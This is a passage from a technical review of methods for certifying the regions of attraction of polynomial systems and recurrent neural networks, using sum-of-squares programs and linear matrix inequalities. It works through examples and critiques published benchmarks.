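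With too few points, the program can overstate ρ. In the extreme case, it only ensures that ρ is no higher than V at the sampled points. Bhat and Nguyen, in *Stability Verification Using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, re-implemented the method for the Van der Pol oscillator with a V of degree four. Their Gram matrix has 10 rows, one for each monomial up to degree three. F therefore lies in a 28-dimensional space of polynomials, which has 27 dimensions on the variety, so the theorem requires 27 real points. They used 11 and obtained ρ = 1.0098, compared with 0.9998 from the ordinary program.

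Bhat and Nguyen suggest that the sampled method may be less conservative, but the higher value it gives is wrong. For the V they print, the rate of change is zero at about (1.216, −0.851), where V is only 1.0007. Their simulations suggest that states somewhat above this level still converge, but V fails to decrease at some of them, so the certificate is not a proof. The rank test they describe requires a rank of only n(n + 1)/2 for n states, which is 3 here.

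### The benchmarks

Shen and Tedrake compare three programs on continuous-time systems: the ordinary one with an SOS multiplier, one with the free multiplier λ, and one that is sampled.

| System | Program | Rows of Gram matrix | Equations | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | SOS multiplier | 45 | 165 | 0.09 |
| | free multiplier | 45 | 152 | 0.07 |
| | sampled | 15 | 29 | 0.01 |
| Ninja star | SOS multiplier | 220 | 540 | failed |
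| | free multiplier | 220 | 632 | failed |
| | sampled | 55 | 78 | 0.13 |
| Pendubot | SOS multiplier | 495 | 4,844 | failed |
| | free multiplier | 495 | 4,840 | 217.96 |
| | sampled | 70 | 118 | 0.33 |

The Pendubot is a two-link arm with one motor. Its model has four states and cubic equations, and the supplied V has degree six. On this model, the sampled program ran about 660 times faster than the one with a free multiplier and returned a larger region. On the Van der Pol oscillator, it ran seven times faster, and all three programs found nearly the whole region of attraction.

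The Ninja star is a two-state system that Shen and Tedrake built to cause numerical trouble. Its equations have degree seven, with coefficients that differ by a factor of about a thousand. They have the form ẋ = (U − 1)∇U with

U = 100x₁⁴ − 384x₁²x₂² + 400x₂⁴,

a construction that *Underactuated Robotics* also uses to produce systems with a known region of attraction, here U < 1. With V = x₁² + x₂², the rate of change of V is −8U(1 − U). All its second derivatives vanish at the origin, so the system does not meet Shen and Tedrake's own condition there. The method still applies, because U is positive away from the origin and V therefore decreases nearby.

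Only the sampled program returned an answer for this system, which Shen and Tedrake describe as tight. It is tight in the sense that no larger level of this V would work. The largest circle inside the star has a radius of 0.22, while the star's points reach 0.73, so the circle covers about a third of the star's area. A V of higher degree could follow the star's shape better.

The largest test is a cart that balances a chain of pendulum links. The sines and cosines of the angles are separate coordinates, and the samples satisfy the equations of motion directly, so the program does not need to invert the mass matrix.

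| Links | Coordinates | Rows of Gram matrix | Samples | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 21 | 45 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 11 | 78 | 179 | 23.67 |
| 5 | 17 | 171 | 390 | 178.78 |
| 7 | 23 | 300 | 690 | 478.37 |
| 9 | 29 | 465 | 1,390 | 723.03 |

Shen's thesis claims 32 states for this test, but its table stops at 29, which is also the conference paper's figure. A chain of N links has 3N + 2 coordinates, so 29 corresponds to nine links and 32 would correspond to ten. These totals count each angle twice, as a sine and a cosine, so the nine-link system has 20 physical states.

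### Did the benchmarks use enough points?

The sizes of the Gram matrices show how many points the theorem requires. On the Pendubot, 70 rows correspond to all monomials up to degree four in four variables. F can then be any of a 495-dimensional family of polynomials, or 494-dimensional on the variety. The same count for the other systems gives:

| System | Real points needed | Complex points needed | Points used |
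|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 44 | 22 | 29 |
| Ninja star (curve U = 1) | 70 | 35 | 78 |
| Pendubot | 494 | 247 | 118 |
| Cart with nine links | over 36,000 | over 18,000 | 1,390 |

The Ninja star has enough sample points, and so does the Van der Pol oscillator if its points were complex. The Pendubot and the nine-link cart have too few either way. Shen and Tedrake report that their samples passed a rank test in each case, and that very few samples are needed in practice. But with fewer than D/2 points, some nonzero polynomial in the space vanishes at all of them, so matching values at those points does not prove that p and F agree on the variety. The regions may still be correct, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

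The larger region on the Pendubot is also hard to explain if the sampling was adequate. Shen and Tedrake argue that working on the variety is intrinsically stronger than using multipliers of limited degree. This can be true for varieties defined by several equations, but the Pendubot's has only one. If p − F vanishes wherever the rate of change V̇ does, and V̇ has no repeated factor, then p − F is a multiple of V̇. Both have degree at most eight here, so the multiple is a constant. Any correct certificate with 70 rows is therefore also a solution of the free-multiplier program with a constant λ. The 495-row program allows this solution too, after multiplication by a power of |x|² if necessary, so in exact arithmetic it should have found a region at least as large. Either the 495-row program lost numerical accuracy, or the 118 sample points were too few.

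By the same argument, the free-multiplier program would also have needed only 70 rows with a constant λ, so part of the 660-fold speedup comes from the choice of degree.

### The program for AlgSig networks

Shen applies the method to networks with the algebraic sigmoid under the name Method II, and uses it on a network that controls a satellite. Let vᵢ be the input of activation i, a linear function of the state x, and let zᵢ be its output. The variety consists of the points (x, z) where

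ΔV(x, z) = 0 and zᵢ² + zᵢ²vᵢ² = vᵢ² for every i.

As before, the inequalities zᵢvᵢ ≥ 0 rule out the wrong sign for zᵢ. The program maximises ρ such that the multipliers lᵢ are SOS and

|x|²(V − ρ) − Σ lᵢzᵢvᵢ is SOS on the variety.

At a nonzero state of the real network where ΔV = 0, every lᵢzᵢvᵢ is non-negative. The first term must therefore also be non-negative, so V ≥ ρ. By the continuity argument, ΔV is then negative at every nonzero state where V < ρ.

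The program printed in the thesis instead has a plus sign before the sum and leaves ΔV = 0 out of its variety. The text just before it lists ΔV = 0 as a condition, so the omission looks like a writing slip. The scalar network x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8σ(x) shows why both differences matter.

With V = x² and z for σ(x),

ΔV = (1.2x − 0.8z)² − x² = (0.2x − 0.8z)(2.2x − 0.8z).

So ΔV is zero where z = x/4 or z = 11x/4. Combining this with z² + z²x² = x² leaves five points: the origin, two real points with x² = 15, and two complex points with x² = −105/121. On all five,

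x²(V − 15) = (32/175)·x²(4z − x)²,

and the right-hand side is a square. At the real points both sides are zero. The level ρ = 15 is therefore feasible with no sign multiplier at all, and no higher level is, because x²(V − ρ) would be negative at x² = 15. The certified set V < 15 is exactly the region of attraction, |x| < √15. With the same V, the multipliers in the previous section reached only |x| ≤ 1.38.

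If the plus sign stays, the program would accept any level, including levels whose sets contain diverging states, so its result would prove nothing. Choosing l = 4(ρ − 15) makes x²(V − ρ) + lzx vanish at both real points, and for every ρ above 16.6 the expression equals a positive multiple of (4z − x)² on the whole variety. If ΔV = 0 is also missing, no ρ above zero is feasible, so the program as printed cannot certify anything. The variety then includes states close to the origin with the wrong sign of z, where x²(V − ρ) is negative and lzx is negative or zero.

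The scalar example is easy partly because its variety has only a few points. Cifuentes and Parrilo note that their method reduces to checking every point in such cases. With more states, the variety is a curve or surface with infinitely many points.

### What the method costs

Sampling only points where each zᵢ has the correct sign does not, in general, remove the need for the sign multipliers. Over the complex numbers, the two branches of z² + z²x² = x² lie on the same irreducible curve, so a polynomial that vanishes on one branch also vanishes on the other. An equality that holds at enough sampled points on the correct branch therefore holds on the wrong one too, and only the multipliers can separate the two. This problem does not arise for the scalar network because ΔV is never zero on the wrong branch except at the origin.

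For a 10-unit JANET with a quadratic V, the program has 20 sign multipliers instead of the 81 SOS multipliers for tanh. If each multiplier is a full quadratic in the 30 variables, they contribute about 10,000 unknowns instead of 40,000. The main Gram matrix still has 496 rows, because the equations that define the variety all have degree four and so make no monomial up to degree two redundant. These equations also reduce D only from 46,376 to 46,355, so a guaranteed result needs almost as many real samples as coefficient matching needs equations. The gain over tanh at this degree comes mainly from exact constraints and fewer multipliers.

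V must also be chosen before sampling, because the variety being sampled depends on it. *Underactuated Robotics* searches for V in the free-multiplier program by alternating between λ and V, but the sampled program has no λ to hold fixed. Shen and Tedrake leave the search for a good V to separate work, and Shen's thesis proposes learning candidates by gradient descent.

The last restriction concerns the activation function, and small networks may be able to avoid it. Shen and Tedrake also treat systems with an uncertain term that lies between two known polynomials. In continuous time, the rate of change of V is linear in that term, so they need only check the two polynomials and keep the lower of the two levels. They demonstrate this on a vehicle following a path with curvature between 0.8 and 1.2. Shen remarks that this method does not generally work in discrete time, because ΔV is no longer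 linear in the uncertain term.

Convexity is enough for the shortcut, even without linearity. If V is convex, as every positive definite quadratic is, then V(f(x)) is convex in any term that enters f linearly, so its maximum over an interval of that term's values occurs at an endpoint. Since tanh lies between AlgSig and its own input, one could verify a tanh network by checking every combination of these two extremes across its activations. In the scalar example, the AlgSig extreme gives the level 15 and the other extreme, x⁺ = 0.4x, is stable everywhere, so the bound for tanh is |x| < √15, the same interval that the AlgSig-based bounds gave earlier. However, the number of combinations doubles with every activation, and a 10-unit JANET with its 20 activations would need 1,048,576 separate checks.

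## What was verified on trained recurrent networks

Shen tests the programs from the two preceding sections on three trained networks. One models an oscillator, one controls a double integrator (a mass that moves without friction), and one controls a satellite.

| | Oscillator | Double integrator | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the network | model | controller | controller |
| Units | 10 | 10 | 8 |
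| Activation | tanh | tanh | AlgSig |
| Measurements | one of two states | position only | five of six states |
| States in the proof | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Program | bounds on tanh (Method I) | bounds on tanh (Method I) | exact, sampled (Method II) |

The thesis gives no running times or volumes for these examples. The only evidence of how much each proof covers is one plot per experiment.

### An oscillator modelled from one measurement

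The oscillator is the Van der Pol system run backwards in time,

ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₁²x₂.

Trajectories that start inside a closed curve spiral into the origin, and those that start outside it grow without limit. The curve reaches about 2.0 in x₁ and 2.7 in x₂.

Shen drew 10,000 starting points from the square where both states lie between −3 and 3, and simulated each for 12 seconds. Recording x₂ every 0.12 seconds gave 100 values per run. Shen discarded x₁ and every run that diverged, so the training data contained no examples of divergence, even though at least 40% of the square lies outside the curve.

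The model starts from the first ten readings of x₂, because a single reading does not determine what happens next. In the test runs that Shen plots, some output curves cross, so the same reading is followed by different outputs. An affine map (a matrix plus an offset) turns the ten readings into a starting state for a 10-unit JANET, which then runs without input. A linear map turns the JANET's state into a prediction of x₂. Training adjusts all the weights together to minimise the mean squared error over the other 90 readings. The four plotted predictions stay close to the true outputs.

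Shen used a quadratic V and quadratic multipliers for the proof. The result is an ellipsoid cᵀPc ≤ ρ in the network's ten-dimensional state space.

### From network states back to measurements

The affine map links the entries of c to quantities that an engineer can measure. Let h be the list of ten readings and c = Gh + g the starting state. A history belongs to the verified set when

(Gh + g)ᵀP(Gh + g) ≤ ρ.

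One can check this by inserting the ten readings. The inequality is quadratic in h, so if G is invertible, the verified histories also form an ellipsoid. If the offset g is nonzero, ten zero readings start the network away from its equilibrium, even though the oscillator is at rest.

To compare the ellipsoid with the oscillator's true region of attraction, Shen sampled starting points densely from the same square, simulated ten steps from each, applied the affine map and checked whether the result lay in the ellipsoid. The plot shows the accepted and rejected points along with the true boundary. The accepted points need not form an ellipse, because the simulation maps the plane of starting points onto a curved surface in the space of histories.

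Some points in the square have no history of ten readings. For example, the exact solution from the corner (3, −3) becomes infinite in less than 0.3 seconds, after three readings.

Shen describes the verified set as conservative but encouragingly close to the oscillator's true region of attraction. Shen attributes the gap to the fact that the network only approximates the oscillator and the ellipsoid is only an inner estimate of the network's region.

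### A controller that sees only position

The double integrator has a position x₁ and a velocity x₂:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u.

The controller measures only x₁. Setting u = Kx₁ with a fixed K cannot stabilise the system, because the closed loop then has eigenvalues 1 ± √K, and for every K at least one of them has absolute value 1 or more. The controller therefore needs memory to estimate the velocity. Shen trained a ten-cell network by reinforcement learning to minimise the size of the position at the end of each run, starting from points in a 6-by-6 square. The control signal u is a linear function of the network's state c.

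The proof concerns the joint state (x₁, x₂, c). The network always starts with c = 0, so the proof covers the starting positions and velocities in the slice of the ellipsoid where c = 0. Later states leave this slice but remain in the ellipsoid. Shen plots the slice against the starting points that converge in simulation and calls the approximation tight. The slice extends well beyond the training square, and Shen gives (10, 1) as an example of a point that training need not visit.

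The ellipsoid has twelve dimensions, two for the plant states and ten for the cells, although Shen calls it six-dimensional. The difference matters for judging scale, because six dimensions would mean a four-cell network and a program with 14 variables, including the activations, instead of 32.

The proof has a more serious problem. As in the scalar example, the bounds on tanh allow zero outputs for small inputs, so a valid proof must cover a network that stays at c = 0 and applies no control when x₁ is small. Without control, a mass at rest away from the origin stays there, so V cannot decrease. Requiring only that V never increase does not help, because a positive definite quadratic V must increase at some states as the mass drifts away. The dynamic bound only makes the requirement stricter.

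The program as described therefore cannot certify this loop at any level. Local bounds that rule out a zero output for nonzero inputs might make a proof possible, but the thesis mentions none for this example. The simulations in the plot are still evidence that the controller works. The oscillator model avoids this problem because a JANET on its own remains stable when its activations are zero.

### A satellite with one hidden state

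The satellite's state consists of three angular velocities ω and three attitude parameters ψ, which are all zero at the target orientation:

Hω̇ = −ω × Hω + u, ψ̇ = ½(ω + ψ × ω + ψψᵀω).

Here u is the vector of three control torques, and H is the diagonal matrix of the moments of inertia 2, 1 and 1. Shen discretised the equations with Euler steps of 0.001 and trained an 8-unit AlgSig network, again by reinforcement learning. The network receives every state except the sixth. Shen then used Method II to compute a region of attraction and plotted two slices of it, together with starting states that are stable in simulation.

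If the states are in the stated order, the unmeasured one is ψ₃, and the target cannot be asymptotically stable. When the satellite is at rest with ψ₁ = ψ₂ = 0 but ψ₃ slightly off target, all five measurements are zero, as they are at the target. If the network's state is also zero, it stays zero, the network applies no torque, and the satellite never moves. Every value of ψ₃ gives such an equilibrium, including values arbitrarily close to the target.

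A correct run of Method II would detect this. The method requires V ≥ ρ at every nonzero state where V stays constant. These equilibria include states where V is arbitrarily small, so no positive ρ meets the requirement.

The experiment may have differed from its description. If the hidden state were an angular velocity, the changing attitude would reveal it. One formula in the thesis also feeds the whole joint state into the activations, so no part of the state would be hidden. The program printed for Method II also has errors, as the previous section showed, so the satellite result should be rechecked before anyone relies on it.

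### A model that cannot diverge

The proofs for the two controllers include the plant's equations. The proof for the oscillator covers only the network, which cannot diverge, although the oscillator itself can.

Each step of a JANET replaces an entry cᵢ by a weighted average of itself, with weight fᵢ, and a value τᵢ between −1 and 1, which is why its state stays bounded. The inputs to the activations are then bounded too, so the gates fᵢ stay below some f̄ < 1, and the τᵢ stay below some τ̄ < 1 in absolute value. Whenever |cᵢ| is above τ̄,

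|cᵢ⁺| − τ̄ ≤ f̄(|cᵢ| − τ̄).

The excess over τ̄ shrinks by at least the factor f̄ at each step. Since τ̄ is less than 1, every entry reaches the interval from −1 to 1 after finitely many steps and stays there. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, proved the same two facts for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates its state by the same kind of averaging.

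The predicted output is a linear function of c, so it is also bounded, and no choice of weights lets the network follow the oscillator for long outside its closed curve.

More data of the same kind would not help. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove that when a system has several attractors, each with its own basin of starting states, black-box models trained on only some of the basins will generally not learn the others unless the model's structure reflects the missing behaviour. The oscillator differs slightly because its outer trajectories escape to infinity instead of approaching a second attractor. But Shen's training data also come from only one side of the boundary, and a JANET's structure rules out the behaviour on the other side.

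A JANET may even have no boundary. If the absolute values in each row of W_c add up to less than 1, the largest |cᵢ| falls at every step, whatever the forget gate does, and the network converges from every starting state. Bonassi and colleagues give a similar condition on the weights of a GRU. Take, for example, a JANET with three units and

W_c = rows (0.761, 0.226, 0), (0, 0.761, 0.226), (−0.226, 0, 0.761).

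Each row adds up to 0.987. At the origin, the network's linear approximation has eigenvalues 0.94 ± 0.10i and 0.77. The first two match, to two decimals, those of the oscillator sampled every 0.12 seconds. The network can therefore imitate the oscillator near the origin even though the network's region of attraction is the whole space. Every ellipsoid is a correct inner estimate of that region, including one that contains histories from outside the oscillator's curve.

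Shen's network has probably learned more than this, because runs that start just inside the curve carry some information about where it lies. But the plot compares the network's ellipsoid with the region of a different system, the oscillator, so a close match does not show that the ellipsoid fills most of the network's own region, which may be far larger. The plot also covers only a two-dimensional surface in a ten-dimensional space. Simulating the network from states outside the ellipsoid would measure how tight its bound is, but Shen does not report doing this.

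### Carrying the guarantee over to the plant

A proof about the model can become a proof about the plant if V falls by more than the model's error can raise it. Let F(x) be the plant's state one step after x, and let g(c) be the network's state one step after c. Let E(x) be the network state that corresponds to x. For the oscillator, E simulates ten readings from x and applies the affine map. The error over one step is

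e(x) = |E(F(x)) − g(E(x))|.

This compares two ways of reaching the next network state: moving the plant and then encoding, or encoding and then moving the network. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance in the area that contains both results, then with c = E(x),

V(E(F(x))) − V(E(x)) ≤ V(g(c)) − V(c) + L·e(x).

So V falls along the plant's trajectory wherever

V(c) − V(g(c)) > L·e(x).

If this holds at every x ≠ 0 with V(E(x)) ≤ ρ, then V(E(x)) is a Lyapunov function for the plant on that set. The set must be bounded, and E must be continuous, with E(x) = 0 exactly when x = 0.

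Usually, one only knows that the error stays below some constant γ. The inequality must then fail close to the origin, where V has almost nothing left to lose. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out what remains. If the model shrinks V by a factor r < 1 at each step, then for the plant

V(E(x_t)) ≤ rᵗV(E(x₀)) + Lγ/(1 − r).

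The plant approaches the set where V(E(x)) is at most Lγ/(1 − r), but it need not converge to the equilibrium. The starting set must also lie within the area where the bounds on V and the error hold.

The scalar network x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8σ(x) with AlgSig shows the effect. Suppose it models a plant with the same state, and that its prediction is wrong by at most 0.1 per step. With V = |x|, the constant L is 1, and the condition becomes

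0.8|x|/√(1+x²) − 0.2|x| > 0.1.

This condition holds for |x| between about 0.17 and 3.33. The network's region of attraction extends to 3.87, but for the plant, one can guarantee only that trajectories from |x| < 3.33 approach the interval |x| ≤ 0.17. No stronger guarantee is possible for an error of this size, because a plant that adds exactly 0.1 to the network's next state at every step has equilibria at 0.17 and 3.33 and diverges from any start above 3.33. If the error can exceed about 0.37, the condition fails everywhere.

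An error that shrinks with the state does less harm. If the error is at most 0.1|x|, the plant's state shrinks at every nonzero x with |x| < 2.47, so all trajectories starting there converge to zero. A model therefore has to be most accurate near the equilibrium, and its equilibrium must match the plant's exactly.

Lutkus and colleagues intend their result for models with no more states than the plant, and test it on a cart with a pole, reduced from four states to two. Shen uses ten network states for two oscillator states, but the derivation above does not depend on the number of states. The extra states also avoid a problem that arises when E compresses the plant's state, which is that E(x) can be close to zero while x is not. Ten readings of x₂ determine both of the oscillator's states, so a small E(x) implies a small x, provided that the affine map does not discard that information.

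Shen's training compares predicted outputs with recorded ones, so it does not directly make e(x) small. Its loss leaves out the difference between the state that the network reaches after one step and the state that the affine map assigns to the history one step later. Two different network states can produce nearly the same outputs for a while, so the predictions can be accurate even when e(x) is large. Lutkus and colleagues include the difference between states in their training loss. For the oscillator, one could also bound e(x) after training, over a region with only two dimensions.

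### Proofs that include the model's error

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, carried out this kind of proof for learned models in continuous time. Their model is a feedforward network φ that approximates the plant's rate of change f from measurements of the full state. They bound its error everywhere from its error at sample points. Suppose that every point of the region lies within δ of a sample, that the error at the samples is at most α, and that f and φ change by at most K_f and K_φ per unit of distance. The error is then at most K_f·δ + α + K_φ·δ everywhere. If the slope of V is at most M, and V falls along the model at a rate of more than β, then V also falls along the plant's trajectories when

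M(K_f·δ + α + K_φ·δ) < β.

For a vehicle following a path, Zhou and colleagues report K_f < 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001, α = 0.007, M = 4.43 and β = 0.1. The left-hand side is then about 0.099, roughly 1% below β. The nearest-sample terms account for more than two-thirds of the error bound, so the proof depends on very dense sampling as well as an accurate network.

They also verified a region for the Van der Pol oscillator, within a radius of 1.2 of the origin. They trained a model with 100 hidden neurons on 9 million samples of both states, whereas Shen started with 10,000 runs and kept only x₂. The verified region was comparable to the one the same method gives with the true equations.

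The method needs a known bound K_f on how fast the unknown dynamics can change, which cannot be learned from data alone. It also needs a separate argument near the origin, where V cannot keep falling at a fixed rate β. Zhou and colleagues assume the plant's linear approximation is known and use a quadratic Lyapunov function to cover a small ball around the equilibrium.

In *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction*, Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues (2026) work directly with the data, without a model. They again assume a known bound on how fast the plant's rate of change varies with its state. Given this bound, each sample limits the possible rates at every other state, and together the samples confine each component of the rate to an interval. They then use a linear program to search for a piecewise linear V that decreases for every rate within these intervals. The proof covers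 every system that fits the data and the bound, so it does not depend on a network's training error. The method is also a continuous-time one, and it assumes that the system behaves safely in a small set around the equilibrium.

For discrete-time models, the framework in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) could treat the error as a disturbance. They study systems x⁺ = f(x, w), where w can take any value in a known bounded set at each step, and look for starting states that lead to a target set under every possible sequence of disturbances. With f(c, w) = g(c) + w and |w| ≤ γ, this describes every plant whose one-step error is at most γ. The target is then a small invariant set around the equilibrium instead of the equilibrium itself, as in the scalar example. Serry and colleagues train a neural network to approximate a function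 whose sublevel sets describe the region, then check the result with formal verification tools.

Applying any of these results to Shen's oscillator model would still require a proven bound on e(x) for network states computed from ten readings of x₂, but the thesis reports only how well the outputs match.

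## Quadratic certificates from linear matrix inequalities

Networks of the additive form x⁺ = Ax + Bσ(Cx) allow a search that takes much less computation. If V and the activation constraints are quadratic and the multipliers are constants, every polynomial in the proof has degree two. Every non-negative polynomial of degree two is SOS, so requiring these polynomials to be SOS is no stricter than requiring them to be non-negative. The program becomes a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite.

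### A global test

Let V(x) = xᵀPx with P positive definite, y = Cx and z = σ(y). Each activation satisfies the sector inequality zᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0. Give each inequality a constant multiplier λᵢ > 0 and require

V(x) − V(Ax + Bz) − 2Σλᵢzᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) > 0 for all (x, z) ≠ (0, 0).

On the real network the sum is never negative, so V falls at every nonzero state. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of the λ's, the left-hand side is a quadratic form in (x, z) whose matrix has the rows

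(P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB − CᵀΛ), (−BᵀPA − ΛC, 2Λ − BᵀPB).

The matrix inequality is linear in P and Λ, so a single SDP finds both. For 10 states and 10 activations, the matrix has 20 rows and the SDP has 65 unknowns. La Bella and colleagues state an equivalent condition with S = P⁻¹ as the unknown, which guarantees that every trajectory converges exponentially.

They also prove that the condition can hold only if A and A + BC are both stable matrices, with the same V as a Lyapunov function for each. Setting z = 0 makes the sum vanish and leaves V(x) > V(Ax), so the linear part must be stable on its own. Setting z = y also makes the sum vanish and leaves V(x) > V((A + BC)x), which is the usual requirement on the linear approximation at the origin.

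The scalar example x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8σ(x) fails the linear matrix inequality because its linear coefficient is 1.2, so P − AᵀPA equals −0.44P, which is negative for every positive P. This result is correct because some states diverge, as they do whenever A has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value.

When A has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the LMI can fail even though the network converges. For example, x⁺ = x − 0.5σ(x) converges from every starting state because x⁺/x always lies between 0.5 and 1, but the LMI fails because P − AᵀPA is zero. The LMI could not have proved convergence here because it would imply an exponential rate, and far from the origin the state moves by at most 0.5 per step. This case matters in practice because many controllers include an integrator, which adds up past errors and has an eigenvalue of 1.

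With one state and one activation, stability of A and A + BC is also sufficient for the LMI to have a solution. The earlier example x⁺ = (x + tanh x)/3 meets this condition because A = 1/3 and A + BC = 2/3. In larger networks, V must decrease under A + BDC for every diagonal matrix D with entries between 0 and 1, and a single quadratic V that does so may not exist.

### A sector that holds only near the equilibrium

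The global sector lets z be zero at any input. Real sigmoids come close to that only relative to very large inputs. For |x| ≤ r, AlgSig satisfies σ(x)/x ≥ α with α = 1/√(1 + r²), so

(z − αx)(x − z) ≥ 0.

The smallest output the constraint now allows is z = αx, and A + αBC has to be stable instead of A. In the scalar example this is 1.2 − 0.8α, which is below 1 exactly when α > 1/4, or r < √15. With r = 3, α is 0.316 and the coefficient is 0.947, so the LMI has a solution and V = x² decreases at every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 3. Since every r below √15 works, the certified intervals together fill the region of attraction. Shen's shifted sectors could not certify any part of it, because they still allow z = 0 near the origin.

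With more states, the proof must also keep each activation's input within its range. The ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 satisfies |Cᵢx| ≤ rᵢ, where Cᵢ is the i-th row of C, exactly when

CᵢP⁻¹Cᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ².

This is another LMI. The local sectors hold inside the ellipsoid, so V decreases there and the next state is also inside the ellipsoid. The argument therefore proves that the ellipsoid is invariant, whereas showing only that V decreases on a fixed set does not prove that set invariant.

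Yin, Seiler and Arcak developed this method for feedforward controllers in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They choose a range for the first layer's inputs and use interval arithmetic to compute ranges for the later layers. For tanh on the range ±r, the sector's lower line has slope tanh(r)/r. If the equilibrium is not at zero, they centre the sector on the point of the curve corresponding to the equilibrium, which also accounts for biases.

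A wider range leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, so V must work for a wider spread of slopes. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of ranges and keeping the largest ellipsoid.

Their pendulum example has a controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, and a motor limited to 0.7 newton metres. The pendulum's own nonlinearity, θ − sin θ, also gets a local sector, valid for angles θ up to 0.73 radians. They allow first-layer inputs of up to 0.1. Since tanh(0.1)/0.1 is 0.997, the first layer is almost linear throughout the certified region. This region is an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular speed. The paper plots it with simulated trajectories but doesn't report how much of the true region it covers.

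### Letting the program choose the sector

La Bella and colleagues adapt local sectors to recurrent networks and build the choice of range into the algorithm. They write the network in terms of q(y) = y − σ(y), the amount by which an activation falls short of its input:

x⁺ = (A + BC)x − Bq(Cx).

For each activation they introduce a number h > 0 and use the inequality σ(y) ≥ hq(y) for positive y, with the inequality reversed for negative y. This is the local sector with α = h/(1 + h). A larger h narrows the sector and shrinks the range of inputs for which it holds.

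The matrix inequality contains the product of h and another unknown, so the algorithm proceeds in steps:

1. Solve an LMI that looks for a small h at which the decrease condition can hold.
2. Fix h at this value for all activations and solve for the largest ellipsoid.
3. Raise h by a small amount and solve again, for a set number of rounds.
4. Keep the largest ellipsoid found.

The "largest" ellipsoid xᵀS⁻¹x ≤ 1 can mean the one with the greatest volume or the one that contains the largest ball. The volume is proportional to √(det S), and maximising log det S is a convex problem. To maximise the ball's radius √γ, one maximises γ subject to S − γI being positive semidefinite. Maximising volume favours ellipsoids that are long in a few directions, even if they are very thin in another, and maximising γ helps avoid such thin regions.

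La Bella and colleagues present optimising the range as an advance on Yin and colleagues, who fix it beforehand. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because Yin and colleagues recommend using a grid, so both procedures try a series of ranges. Both also tie the ranges of all neurons to one number.

The conditions are feasible for some h if and only if A + BC is stable, so the method certifies an ellipsoid whenever the eigenvalue test at the origin succeeds.

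### Comparing the sigmoid with a saturation

Their other condition needs only one LMI. It builds on a result that Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech proved in 2005 for the saturation function sat(y), which clips its input to between −1 and 1. Let dz(y) = y − sat(y) be the part that gets clipped off. Then for any row vector h,

dz(y)·(sat(y) + hx) ≥ 0 whenever |hx| ≤ 1.

If y is within the limits, dz(y) is zero. If y is outside them, sat(y) is 1 or −1 with the same sign as dz(y), and adding a number of size at most 1 cannot reverse that sign. The vector h is free, so the program can adjust the shape of the region where the inequality applies. A change of variables makes the problem convex.

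This argument fails for a smooth sigmoid, which falls short of its input even inside the limits. At y = 0.5, tanh(y) is 0.462 and the shortfall is 0.038. If hx is −1, the product 0.038·(0.462 − 1) is negative. La Bella and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into dz(y) and the remainder ψ(y) = sat(y) − σ(y). The remainder lies between 0 and θy, where θ is the largest value of ψ(y)/y. θ is 0.238 for tanh and 0.293 for AlgSig, both reached at y = 1. La Bella et al. confirm these numerical sector bounds with the proof assistant Coq. The LMI combines the saturation inequality for dz with the sector for ψ.

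On the scalar example one can work out the result by hand. The update is x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.8(dz(x) + ψ(x)). With h = −k for some k between 0 and 1, the saturation inequality limits dz(x)/x to at most 1 − k for |x| ≤ 1/k. The LMI has a solution exactly when

0.4 + 0.8(1 − k + θ) < 1,

which means k > 0.25 + θ. The certified intervals therefore stop at 1/(0.25 + θ):

| Condition | AlgSig | tanh |
|---|---|---|
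| True border | 3.87 | 4.00 |
| Global sector | none | none |
| Saturation and remainder | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| Narrowed sector | 3.87 | 4.00 |

The saturation condition recovers only about half of the interval because it adds two worst cases that never occur at the same x. The ratio ψ(x)/x peaks at |x| = 1, where dz(x) is still zero.

The fixed value of θ can also make the condition impossible to satisfy. The network x⁺ = 1.7x − 0.8 tanh(x) has slope 0.9 at the origin and converges to the origin from |x| < 0.66. The saturation condition requires 0.9 + 0.8·0.238 to be less than 1, but this sum is 1.09, so the LMI has no solution. The narrowed sector certifies every interval up to the boundary of this region.

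### Results on a chemical process

In the simulations of La Bella and colleagues, by contrast, the saturation condition gave the larger region whenever both conditions had a solution. A likely reason is that its free vectors can adapt the region to several states at once, whereas the algorithm for the narrowed sector raises a single h for all activations. With only one state, the region has no shape to adapt. Every certified ellipsoid is a valid inner estimate, so one can run both methods and take the union of their ellipsoids.

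The test concerns a pH neutralisation process, in which the flow of an alkaline solution controls the pH of a mixture. The network has three tanh units and was trained on 70% of 30,000 samples simulated at 25-second intervals. Solving the program gave both a controller with an integrator and a certified region for the closed loop. The global condition had no solution because of the integrator, as the lemma implies.

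They used the ball objective and varied how strongly the controller had to suppress disturbances. Requiring stronger suppression made the certified regions smaller under both conditions. With more than three network units, the design based on the saturation condition had numerical problems, while the one based on the narrowed sector produced a solution at every size they tried, up to 50 units.

These results concern designing a controller, which is harder than certifying a given network because the feedback gain is also unknown. The region applies to the network model with its controller, and the paper does not compare it with the model's true region of attraction. In simulations on the original process model, the controllers reached the target pH.

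### Which networks fit

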